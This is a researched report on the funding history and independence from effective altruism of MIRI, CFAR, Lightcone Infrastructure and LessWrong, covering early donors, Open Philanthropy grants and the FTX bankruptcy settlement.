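# The independence of MIRI, LessWrong and Lightcone from effective altruism

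## The organisations and what independence means here

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Lightcone Infrastructure and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) are nonprofits in Berkeley, California. LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are websites that Lightcone runs. All five belong to the rationalist community, a network that formed from about 2006 around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blog Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong. Its members set out to reason better, and many came to think that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life.

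Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. It took that name in 2011. It overlaps with the rationalist community, and the two have long shared donors, staff and readers. Whether the rationalist organisations are independent of EA depends partly on what "independent" means and partly on who legally controls them.

### MIRI and CFAR

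MIRI is the oldest of the five. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and until about 2022 it worked mainly on technical research into how people could build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It has since turned to warning people not to build such systems for now. MIRI (2025) describes two main teams. The communications team has roughly seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, and spent much of 2025 on the pair's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The technical governance team works out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, and has drafted an international agreement. MIRI also still does a small amount of in-house alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

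MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a US charity whose donors can claim tax deductions for their gifts. A board of directors governs it, and each year it files a Form 990, a public return that lists its income, spending, directors and best-paid staff. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an online collection of these returns by the US news organisation ProPublica, goes back to 2001. The 2024 return lists Yudkowsky as chair and head researcher, Soares as president and Malo Bourgon as chief executive.

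CFAR teaches reasoning. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 gives 2011 as its year of formation and describes four-day workshops where participants practise mental techniques drawn from psychology and cognitive science. CFAR is a separate charity with its own board, but that board overlaps with MIRI's, since Anna Salamon, CFAR's president, sits on both. CFAR is relevant to this report more for what developed within it than for its workshops.

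### How Lightcone grew inside CFAR

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays and discussion. Oliver Habryka, now Lightcone's chief executive, writes in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to support, that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012. By 2016 its activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Habryka decided in 2017 to rewrite the forum software from scratch, launched the new version late that year and recruited a team to run it. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, bet against the revival and conceded the bet four years later.

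In 2018 the same team started the AI Alignment Forum, a subset of LessWrong for discussing existential risk from AI and the technical problems of alignment. Neither website is a legal entity, so neither has a board or files a tax return, and donors who want to support one have to give to whichever charity employs the people who run it.

CFAR was the fiscal sponsor of the relaunched LessWrong. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that takes in donations for a project, employs its people and signs its contracts, so that the project can operate without a charity of its own. The LessWrong team said that it kept full autonomy over its internal decisions and the website, and that the two were essentially different organisations, with no overlap in management beyond one person who filed taxes and expenses for both. Formally, though, they were one organisation, and CFAR's board was responsible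 for it.

The LessWrong team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure because its work had grown beyond the website. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (October 2021), Habryka listed its other projects: grant-making software, hundreds of meetups, a retreat for people working on extinction risk, and an office in the Bay Area. The old name was also ambiguous, since "LessWrong" had come to mean the website, the group that ran it and the larger group around both. After the change, Lightcone was still legally a project of CFAR.

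CFAR's returns show how large the project became relative to its host. The 2022 return places most of CFAR's research activities under the "Lightcone" brand. It also records that CFAR bought the Rose Garden Inn that year, a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone turned into the Lighthaven campus. According to the filings in ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, CFAR's total assets rose from $4.4M at the end of 2021 to $26.1M a year later. The 2023 return lists eight people with the title "team lead", including Habryka. CFAR's reported income for these years includes that of LessWrong and the hotel, as well as its workshops.

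Lightcone then became its own charity. In his Manifund appeal, written about seven years into the work, Habryka announced a new 501(c)(3) that he would run, replacing the sponsorship. Many staff would move with him, while others would remain employed by CFAR and work for the new charity under contract, at least at first. Charity Navigator's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* confirms the separate registration. Impala's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*, which reproduces part of the new charity's Form 990, shows that its programmes in 2024 included LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The split was gradual, with no single day on which Lightcone left CFAR.

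Lightcone now runs the two websites and Lighthaven, where it rents space to outside conferences and research programmes and holds some of its own events. It also builds websites for other groups, including the 2025 sites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and for MIRI's book.

### Effective altruism and its largest source of money

Most of the EA money discussed here comes from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Coacci, in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that they have given more than $4 billion, including over $600M in 2025, and attributes most of this giving to effective altruist ideas. Much of the money went to causes unrelated to AI. The largest grants include at least $300M to the Malaria Consortium.

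A typical grant passes through two organisations. Moskovitz and Tuna put money into Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna co-founded in 2011 and chairs. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in 2017. Its staff investigate possible grantees and recommend grants to Good Ventures, specifying an amount, a period and a purpose for each. Good Ventures then decides whether to pay. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but this report uses the older name because most of the events it covers came before the change.

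This is why Open Philanthropy's announcements describe it as recommending money rather than giving it. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023), for instance, reports that it "recommended two grants totaling $2,960,000 over two years". For years the distinction made little practical difference to grantees, but it matters because either organisation can refuse funding. Open Philanthropy's staff can decide that a project is not worth the money, or Good Ventures can decline to fund a whole kind of work whatever the staff think of it, as it did in 2024 with rationalist community work. In the second case, a grantee can lose funding even if the staff who evaluated it still think well of it.

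The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly advises a different donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. It sets the amounts through the S-process, which combines the judgements of several evaluators and runs on software that Lightcone's team helped to build.

### Three tests

People who call MIRI or Lightcone "independent of EA", or deny it, are often answering different questions. Three of them are worth keeping apart.

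*Financial independence* is the ability to keep operating if EA-linked funders withdraw. It depends on the organisation's spending, its remaining income and its reserves. If the remaining income covers the spending, the organisation can continue indefinitely. If not, dividing the reserves by the monthly shortfall gives the number of months it has to find new donors or cut costs. MIRI's stated goal is to hold at least two years of spending in reserve, which would let it operate for at least two years at the same level of spending even with no income. Reserves eventually run out, however, so a charity can look secure for years after a large gift that won't be repeated, even if its regular income doesn't cover its spending.

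How financially independent these organisations appear depends on which funders count as EA-linked, and some are hard to classify. Good Ventures clearly counts. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10M directly in 2026, after his foundation had stopped funding rationalist community work, and this could be seen as either EA money or a personal decision. Tallinn is also hard to classify because his giving reaches people in both communities.

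*Institutional independence* means that EA organisations do not control an organisation's staff, board, grants or strategy. For a US charity, an assessment should start with the board, which can replace the chief executive and has the final say on the budget. Salamon's two seats link MIRI to CFAR but do not by themselves link either one to EA, so an assessment has to consider which organisations shared directors come from as well as how many there are.

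A funder without a board seat can still shape a charity by choosing what to pay for. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.59M for Lightcone to spend on LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Lightcone's leaders remained free to continue that other work if they found someone else to pay for it. The test of independence therefore has to distinguish this kind of financial pressure from control.

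An organisation has a *separate lineage* if its founders, early money and ideas came from outside effective altruism. Later grants cannot change this, whereas the results of the other two tests can change within a year. MIRI and LessWrong both existed before the movement took its name in 2011, which is some evidence of separate lineage. But dates do not settle the question, because people who later called themselves effective altruists were also active before 2011, and because Lightcone and the Alignment Forum started well after it, though they came out of LessWrong.

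An organisation can pass some of these tests and fail others, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two engineers founded the Northgate Institute in 1998 with their own savings to study dam safety, and that they still choose its board and its research. The institute spends $2M a year, of which an EA foundation now gives $1.8M and small donors give the rest, and it has $300,000 in the bank. Northgate has a separate lineage, and it has institutional independence as long as the foundation doesn't interfere in its decisions. But it fails the financial test badly, because without the foundation's money it would fall short by $150,000 a month and use up its savings in two months.

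Suppose the foundation now makes a final, irrevocable gift of $40M in return for the right to appoint most of the board. At 5% a year, the endowment yields $2M annually, so Northgate can pay its bills even if no EA funder ever gives it money again. The gift makes Northgate financially independent but ends its institutional independence, and its lineage remains what it was in 1998.

### Timeline, 2000 to 2026

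| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | MIRI begins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| About 2006 | The rationalist community starts to form around Yudkowsky's writing and Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| 2011 | Effective altruism takes its name; Good Ventures and CFAR begin |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent; Habryka relaunches LessWrong |
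| 2018 | The LessWrong team starts the AI Alignment Forum |
| 2021 | The LessWrong team becomes Lightcone Infrastructure, still within CFAR |
| 2022 | CFAR buys the Rose Garden Inn, the future Lighthaven campus |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy recommends $2.96M for Lightcone, including an exit grant |
| 2024 | Good Ventures stops funding rationalist community work; Lightcone operates programmes as its own charity |
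| 2025 | MIRI holds its first fundraiser in six years; Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Moskovitz gives MIRI $10M directly |

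## Who paid for the Singularity Institute before effective altruism

MIRI's claim to have origins separate from effective altruism depends partly on who funded its first decade. It was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013, and for most of that time it relied on donations from a few wealthy people in the technology industry. Its founders funded it at first, and the investor Peter Thiel became its main donor in about 2006. Much of the remaining money came from a yearly conference and from readers of Yudkowsky's essays.

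### The founders' money

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. Its official purpose at the time, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status, so the founders were presumably its only source of money for the first eight months.

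It is unclear how much the Atkinses gave. They do not appear in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of lifetime totals last updated in April 2026, but it includes only donors of $5,000 or more who want public recognition. MIRI has posted its tax returns for every year since 2000, though the figures ProPublica has extracted from them start in 2010.

The most useful source for the years before that is *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), whose title uses the initials of the institute's full name. A LessWrong reader with no ties to the institute reviewed its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and wrote the examination while deciding whether to donate. In the early years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and the returns include a note that, because he was also an officer, no public funds went into these grants. The founders are therefore the most likely source of his pay, although the LessWrong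 reader did not identify who supplied it.

The sums were small. The institute's 2006 return gives an opening balance of $95,105, but the 2005 return implies $165,284. A reader of the returns suspected that the institute had left some programme expenses out of its 2005 calculations, and found no sign that money was missing.

### Thiel and the matching challenges

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed its first large matching challenge, promising to match other people's donations dollar for dollar up to $100,000. By the time the challenge closed in February 2006, they had given enough for the full match.

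A match gives smaller donors a reason to give now, and it lets the large donor see whether anyone else wants the charity to exist. It is harder to tell how much extra money a match brings in, since some of the smaller donors would have given anyway, and perhaps the large donor would have too.

Donations to the institute rose steadily from 2006, which the LessWrong reader attributed to new large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Their combined $323,000 made up most of that year's donations. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a site for life-extension enthusiasts, credits Thiel with half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, which would be $200,000. Both figures could be right if he paid over more than one year or if the matching challenge fell short of its goal. The LessWrong reader also warned that the list of gifts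 was incomplete. A matching pledge only sets the most that a donor might pay, so it is safer to count the money received.

Most of this money came without a visible earmark, so nobody can trace Thiel's dollars to particular projects. The institute's overall spending is clearer. Officers' pay jumped in 2006, when Yudkowsky moved from grants to a salary. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff about the institute's finances. Karnofsky (2011) recorded annual salaries of about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the institute's president Michael Vassar, $50,000 for its chief operating officer Amy Willey and $36,000 for Anna Salamon. These salaries made up nearly half of a budget of around $500,000.

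Another $15,000 a month went on the Visiting Fellows programme, which brought people to the Bay Area to work with the staff. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) offered room, board and, if needed, airfare, but no stipend. By 2011 a few of those involved also received $1,500 a month. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost.

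They also estimated that the institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His share would then be between 36% and 50%. The 2010 tax return lists total revenue of $914,898, which suggests a lower share, since $250,000 is 27% of that. Both sides had agreed that the interview figures were rough.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Programme income | Spending |
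|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 |

These are ProPublica's figures for calendar years. Willey sent Karnofsky the only figure for 2009, total gross receipts of $631,794, after the interview.

*SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the LessWrong analysis, concluded that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut its services. That looks slightly too pessimistic for 2010, when the institute would still have had about $665,000 in revenue against $645,000 in spending without Thiel's $250,000. But spending grew by almost half the next year. If the institute had lost a gift of that size in 2011, it would have run a deficit of about $259,000, and its net assets of $440,000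 would have lasted about 20 months at that rate. It could have survived for a while without Thiel, but it would probably have needed to find another donor to replace him.

A theft had already reduced the institute's reserves in 2009. The institute reported losing $118,803, almost a fifth of that year's gross receipts, and pursued a criminal case. The board changed considerably around this time. According to a well-informed comment under the LessWrong analysis, its members in 2011 were three recent major donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky, which would have given donors a majority of the votes. The 2014 return lists Edwin Evans, a large donor, as chairman, and he was still a director ten years later.

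### The Singularity Summits

In 2006 the institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference on artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies. The first took place at Stanford University. Attendance was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors.

The Summit supplied all of the institute's programme income in the years the LessWrong reader examined, and that income, before costs, reached 30% of total revenue in 2011. The 2007 event had cost $101,577, and costs rose every year after that. Staff told Karnofsky that the Summit brought in only slightly more than it cost, so most of the ticket money apparently went back into running the conference. The institute therefore depended on donors more than it appears from its tax returns.

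The Summit probably mattered more for the people it attracted. The LessWrong reader thought it would help with future fundraising because attendees would meet one another and the press would cover the event. MIRI was later less sure about the effect on donations. Its *2013 in Review* (2014) notes that some supporters gave less, or nothing, because they had bought tickets.

The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, and its programme income fell to $1,203 in 2013. Its returns list $332,324 from asset sales for 2012 and $365,806 for 2013. Some of that may have come from the sale of the Summit, but the extracted figures do not list the assets sold.

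### Readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

The LessWrong reader had expected the institute to depend on small gifts from futurists and rationalists, and admitted to having been badly wrong. The smallest donors seem to have contributed little. Louie Helm, who coordinated fundraising for the institute, wrote in a comment under the analysis that its Facebook donation page was stuck at $9,606. The institute's contributions for 2010 alone came to $756,002.

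Yudkowsky's writing did bring in larger donors. In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four named his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The survey did not weight answers by gift size and left out people who had stopped giving before 2013, so it is weak evidence of who funded the institute in 2005.

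In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor says discussions on LessWrong convinced them that making AI safe was more urgent than the causes they had cared about before. Only after being convinced did they look through the institute's papers and check some facts. Another donor, commenting on *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), reported posting a cheque for $10,000 and being happier with the organisation than ever before.

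That winter's challenge was meant to find more people like them. Thiel matched ordinary donations one for one. Muehlhauser, then executive director, explained in MIRI's newsletter that Thiel would add three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. A first gift of $5,000 would bring MIRI $20,000.

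MIRI's review of 2013 has the most complete breakdown of income from this period. The breakdown covers March 2013 through February 2014, to avoid splitting each winter fundraiser across two years, so its totals differ from those in the tax return.

| Source, March 2013 to February 2014 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
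| Other individuals, with corporate matching | $690,000 |
| Investling, in kind | $89,000 |
| "Give for Free" schemes | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn together gave 53% of this. McCaleb, who developed the Ripple currency exchange, was a new donor, and MIRI (2015) said his gift let it expand its research programme sooner than planned. The $690,000 from other individuals is the closest available figure for small donors, but it includes money from people who gave $10,000 or more. About half of the larger donors who answered the survey said they were excited by MIRI's new focus on technical research. Some who had cared more about teaching rationality had switched to funding CFAR, as MIRI had intended when the two separated.

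Tallinn's early giving is harder to determine than Thiel's. The staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute their arguments, had found nobody, and was now a donor. MIRI puts his lifetime total at $1,631,447, almost the same as the Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000, but much of Tallinn's money is recent. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now ranks him just above the Thiel Foundation among its largest donors. A copy of the page from when the newest return was for 2022 placed him below the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that has given $1,101,000. If both copies rank donors by amount, at least $530,000 of Tallinn's total came later. His lifetime total is therefore not a good measure of his support for the Singularity Institute.

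### The first effective altruist donors

Donor lists do not record whether donors considered themselves effective altruists, so the first effective altruist donor cannot be identified from them. By 2013, MIRI was treating effective altruists as a group it could raise money from. In its review of that year, MIRI acknowledged that it had trouble winning donors who had not already spent time around effective altruism, applied rationality or the study of existential risk, and said it would keep looking for donors mainly in those circles. In 2014, its staff gave four talks at the Effective Altruism Retreat and Summit. *Top Contributors* lists $204,167 from Raising for Effective Giving, an effective altruist fundraising group, but gives no date.

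Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, announced its 2015 summer fundraiser on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Soares (2015) argued that advanced AI could do enormous good or harm, that few people were working on making it safe, and that donating to MIRI was therefore "a very highly leveraged way to do good". He closed by thanking readers for being effective altruists, wherever they chose to give.

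Soares also set out what MIRI would do with different amounts of money, which is something effective altruists commonly want to know about a charity:

- $250,000 would pay for one to three more researchers.
- $500,000 would let the team grow to ten.
- $1.5M would pay for someone to recruit mathematicians worldwide, and for more competitive job offers.
- $3M would strengthen basic operations and start to lengthen MIRI's reserves.
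- $6M would start a second research team with a different approach.

Large donors who would normally have put up matching funds gave directly this time, so nobody's gift depended on anyone else's. In its largest fundraiser up to then, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors and passed the second target. The average gift was about $2,400, though a few large donors could account for much of the total. The total equaled about 40% of the contributions on MIRI's 2015 tax return.

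The total covers everyone who gave during the drive, so it would be an overstatement to call all of it effective altruist money. Soares did not separate Forum readers from LessWrong regulars or people who had been donating for ten years.

### Was the early money "pre-EA"?

Most of the Singularity Institute's early funding came before effective altruism, since the institute had been running for more than a decade when the movement took its name. The early donors whose reasons are on record also had interests other than effective altruism in mind. Chris Haley, for example, a systems manager in Atlanta whom MIRI credits with $60,450, was a futurist who gave to futurist causes. In *About*, a profile on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Haley describes supporting the Singularity Institute in the same year as Lifeboat and the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. Haley's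 list of "Singularity Heroes" includes both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

GiveWell provides more direct evidence, because it was already advising donors on how to do the most good when it looked at the institute before 2012. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that people at the institute thought carefully about how to do as much good as possible, and that their values overlapped strongly with GiveWell's. He still did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, a view he explained at length in a 2012 critique. The institute was not asking for GiveWell's recommendation at that point either. Its early money therefore came from elsewhere, but the overlap in values began before effective altruism had a name, which weakens any claim that the institute and the movement were unrelated.

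Donors' later activities complicate the label further. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and later became a major grantmaker. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a research grants programme with $10M from Elon Musk and $1.2M from Open Philanthropy, and MIRI researchers received money from four of the grants. By then, MIRI could receive money through an organisation that one of its early donors had co-founded and that an effective altruist funder was helping to fund.

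Tallinn's earlier gifts still weren't effective altruist ones, since he was supporting the institute before the movement had much money to offer it. "Pre-EA" is a fair description of the money up to about 2010, especially the money from Thiel, whose foundation MIRI now lists among its past contributors. It fits the years from 2011 to 2013 less well. A programmer who sent MIRI $5,000 in 2013 might have read LessWrong since 2009 and started calling themselves an effective altruist in 2012, but MIRI's accounts would record only the amount.

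## The years of Open Philanthropy and FTX money

Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to MIRI in 2016, and by 2020 it was paying for more than half of MIRI's planned budget. Its grants over those years totaled $14.8M, about nine times the lifetime total that MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation. It also supported CFAR and the LessWrong team. In 2022 Lightcone began receiving money from a second funder with close ties to effective altruism, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed later that year.

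### Grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

| Award date | Amount | Term | Open Philanthropy's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | MIRI's research might be worth more than it seemed, and MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A leading machine learning researcher thought very highly of one MIRI result |
| Between 2017 and 2020 | $150,000 | – | To help programmers move into AI safety |
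| February 2019, with more added in November | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Much the same case as before |
| February 2020, announced in April | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Much the same case as before |

Four of the five grants were for general support, so MIRI could decide how to spend them. The fifth paid for stipends and guidance for people considering changing careers, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. The table leaves out money that MIRI received only to pass on to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI. This was $100,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki, and another $50,000 in November 2020, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*.

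Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* puts its own share of the 2020 grant at $6,243,750. The remaining $1.46M was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership. In an update to its announcement, MIRI (2020) said that other, unnamed funders had supplied the money and the grant stayed the same size. Open Philanthropy's role as intermediary thus protected MIRI from the loss of a donor, but also left MIRI with little say in whose money it received.

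Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget grew with each round. The first grant was worth about a quarter of MIRI's roughly $2M budget. In 2017 Open Philanthropy set out to cover about half. By 2020 the new grant and the remainder of the previous one came to $4.38M a year, which MIRI expected to cover roughly 60% of its spending in 2020 and 2021. That implies a planned budget of about $7.3M a year. Because MIRI's budget was also growing, Open Philanthropy's annual contribution rose almost ninefold in four years.

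### The 2016 review

The first grant followed an investigation that was unusually long for a grant of its size. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the award to August 2016. The decision mainly reflected the judgements of three people. One was Holden Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, who had examined the institute for GiveWell in 2011 and criticised it in 2012.

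Most of MIRI's research at the time concerned "agent foundations", the mathematics of how a highly reliable reasoning system would work. Few people outside MIRI knew the subject well enough to assess the research. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially good. It preferred work by newer staff because it wanted to know whether additional researchers would be worth paying for.

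Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result was still confidential and had no written paper, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who handled AI grants at Open Philanthropy, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

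Their verdict was mostly negative. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It likened the combined output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. One paper did impress its outside reviewer. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

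Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and that MIRI had too little contact with academia and practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy still decided to fund MIRI, largely for reasons other than the papers. It thought the reviewers might have been wrong, and that MIRI's pessimism about standard approaches made it useful to a small field. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else did. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's staff deserved some compensation for the great deal of time they had spent on the review.

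The size of the grant was a compromise. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5M a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more researchers, but rejected that option because it had doubts about the research. It thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5M a year, and chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal its attitude, so the grant was partly a message to other donors about how highly to rate MIRI.

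In its announcement, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and said that most of the objections were reasonable and that it had roughly predicted them. It disagreed with the reviewers about the value of two of the papers, because they had led directly to the fifth result, which it considered much more important.

### Logical induction and the committee

That result was logical induction, which concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI had considered it more impressive than its older work, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy found a respected machine learning researcher who agreed. The researcher's very positive review was the main reason for a larger grant of $3.75M over three years.

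One favourable reviewer is weak evidence for so large an increase. Open Philanthropy explained that it would not normally have made such a grant on this basis alone, and that most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. But the review strengthened the case that MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

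From 2019, Open Philanthropy based the size of its grants to MIRI on the combined judgements of its committee for effective altruism support. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains the amount this way and says that the pros and cons of the grant were much as before. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large. Neither announcement mentions a new review of MIRI's research, although in 2016 Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. Its published reasons therefore explain the first two amounts much better than the last two, which made up most of the money.

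Open Philanthropy filed its MIRI grants under AI risk, but its choice of committee for the later amounts shows that it also classed MIRI as an EA organisation. The committee chose grant amounts for EA organisations, and *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* names it as the investigator of two grants, totalling $7.5M, to one of the movement's central organisations. The 2016 write-up had already called MIRI part of the effective altruism community and described its values as particularly close to Open Philanthropy's own.

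### CFAR, LessWrong and Lightcone

Open Philanthropy lists seven CFAR grants up to 2022. Together with one grant for LessWrong and two final grants for Lightcone, they total $9.1M.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | May 2016 | $304,000 over two years | SPARC, a summer programme for talented high school students |
| CFAR | 2016 | $1,035,000 over two years | Better management, workshops and a European version of SPARC |
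| CFAR | Between 2016 and 2018 | $340,000 | European Summer Program on Rationality |
| CFAR | 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC |
| CFAR | 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support |
| CFAR | 2020 | $375,000 | General support |
| LessWrong | April 2020 | $300,000 | The website, and the team's work on other rationalist and EA sites |
| CFAR | August 2022 | $700,000 over two years | SPARC |
| Lightcone | September 2022 | $4,500,000 over two years | General support, including for its offices and LessWrong |

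Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* and Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* give the dates and terms of the first and eighth grants. Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* records the LessWrong grant. Open Philanthropy announced the Lightcone money as two grants, which Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* dates to September 2022.

Open Philanthropy wanted these organisations to bring talented people into the causes it cared about. When it granted CFAR $1,035,000, it said its main interest in CFAR's workshops was that they introduced people to the EA community or strengthened their ties to it. It thought CFAR's management fell below its usual standard, but that a lack of money was part of the problem. So it based the grant on a list of costs, including $360,000 a year for organisational improvements such as higher salaries and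 outside accountants, $100,000 for workshop scholarships and $120,000 for the European summer programme.

By 2020 Open Philanthropy was also using surveys. It asked people whom it considered to be doing good work in its priority areas what had helped them get there, and weighted their answers by how much impact it expected from each person. Dividing an organisation's budget by its share of the credit gave a rough cost per unit of impact. Oliver Habryka reproduced some of the results in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising appeal:

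| Organisation | Cost per unit of impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, an EA careers service | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

By the survey numbers, LessWrong was a cheaper way of finding people for EA causes than EA's central organisation. SPARC also looks cheap, partly because volunteers do much of the work. The survey was one of many inputs, and Habryka was using the numbers to ask for donations, but they fit the grants that followed. After 2020 the list shows no further general support for CFAR, while SPARC received its largest grant and the LessWrong team's funding rose from $300,000 to $4.5M.

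### The FTX Future Fund

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. In 2022 its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave large sums to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. By Habryka's count, Lightcone received about $4M in grants that year and spent most of it on its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. FTX also covered a $1M deposit for the purchase of the Rose Garden Inn. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later.

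US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate sue for money that the company gave away shortly before it collapsed, so that creditors can share it. Charities are vulnerable to these claims because they usually give donors nothing of financial value in return. A charity can be sued even if it knew nothing of any fraud and has already spent the money.

Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all of its grants by the time FTX failed. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000 to settle, but it rejected the offer. On 13 May 2024 the estate sued CFAR, Lightcone, the FTX Foundation and the company through which Lightcone held the hotel (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). CFAR was a defendant because it was still Lightcone's fiscal sponsor when the money arrived.

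The estate demanded about $5M, roughly the sum of the grants and the deposit. It claimed that this money had helped buy the hotel, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024). Habryka maintains that FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for the campus. This claim is compatible with his account of the grants, but the deposit complicates it. He says that Lightcone never owned the deposit and that it was still with the title company, the firm handling the sale, when the estate sued.

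The two sides settled for $1.7M, which Jaan Tallinn and the company behind SFF provided, partly as an advance on future grants. Habryka later wrote that Lightcone had returned around half of what it received from FTX and spent another 15% on lawyers. If he was counting only the $4M in grants, the settlement would be about 43% of the total, somewhat less than half, and the legal fees would come to about $600,000.

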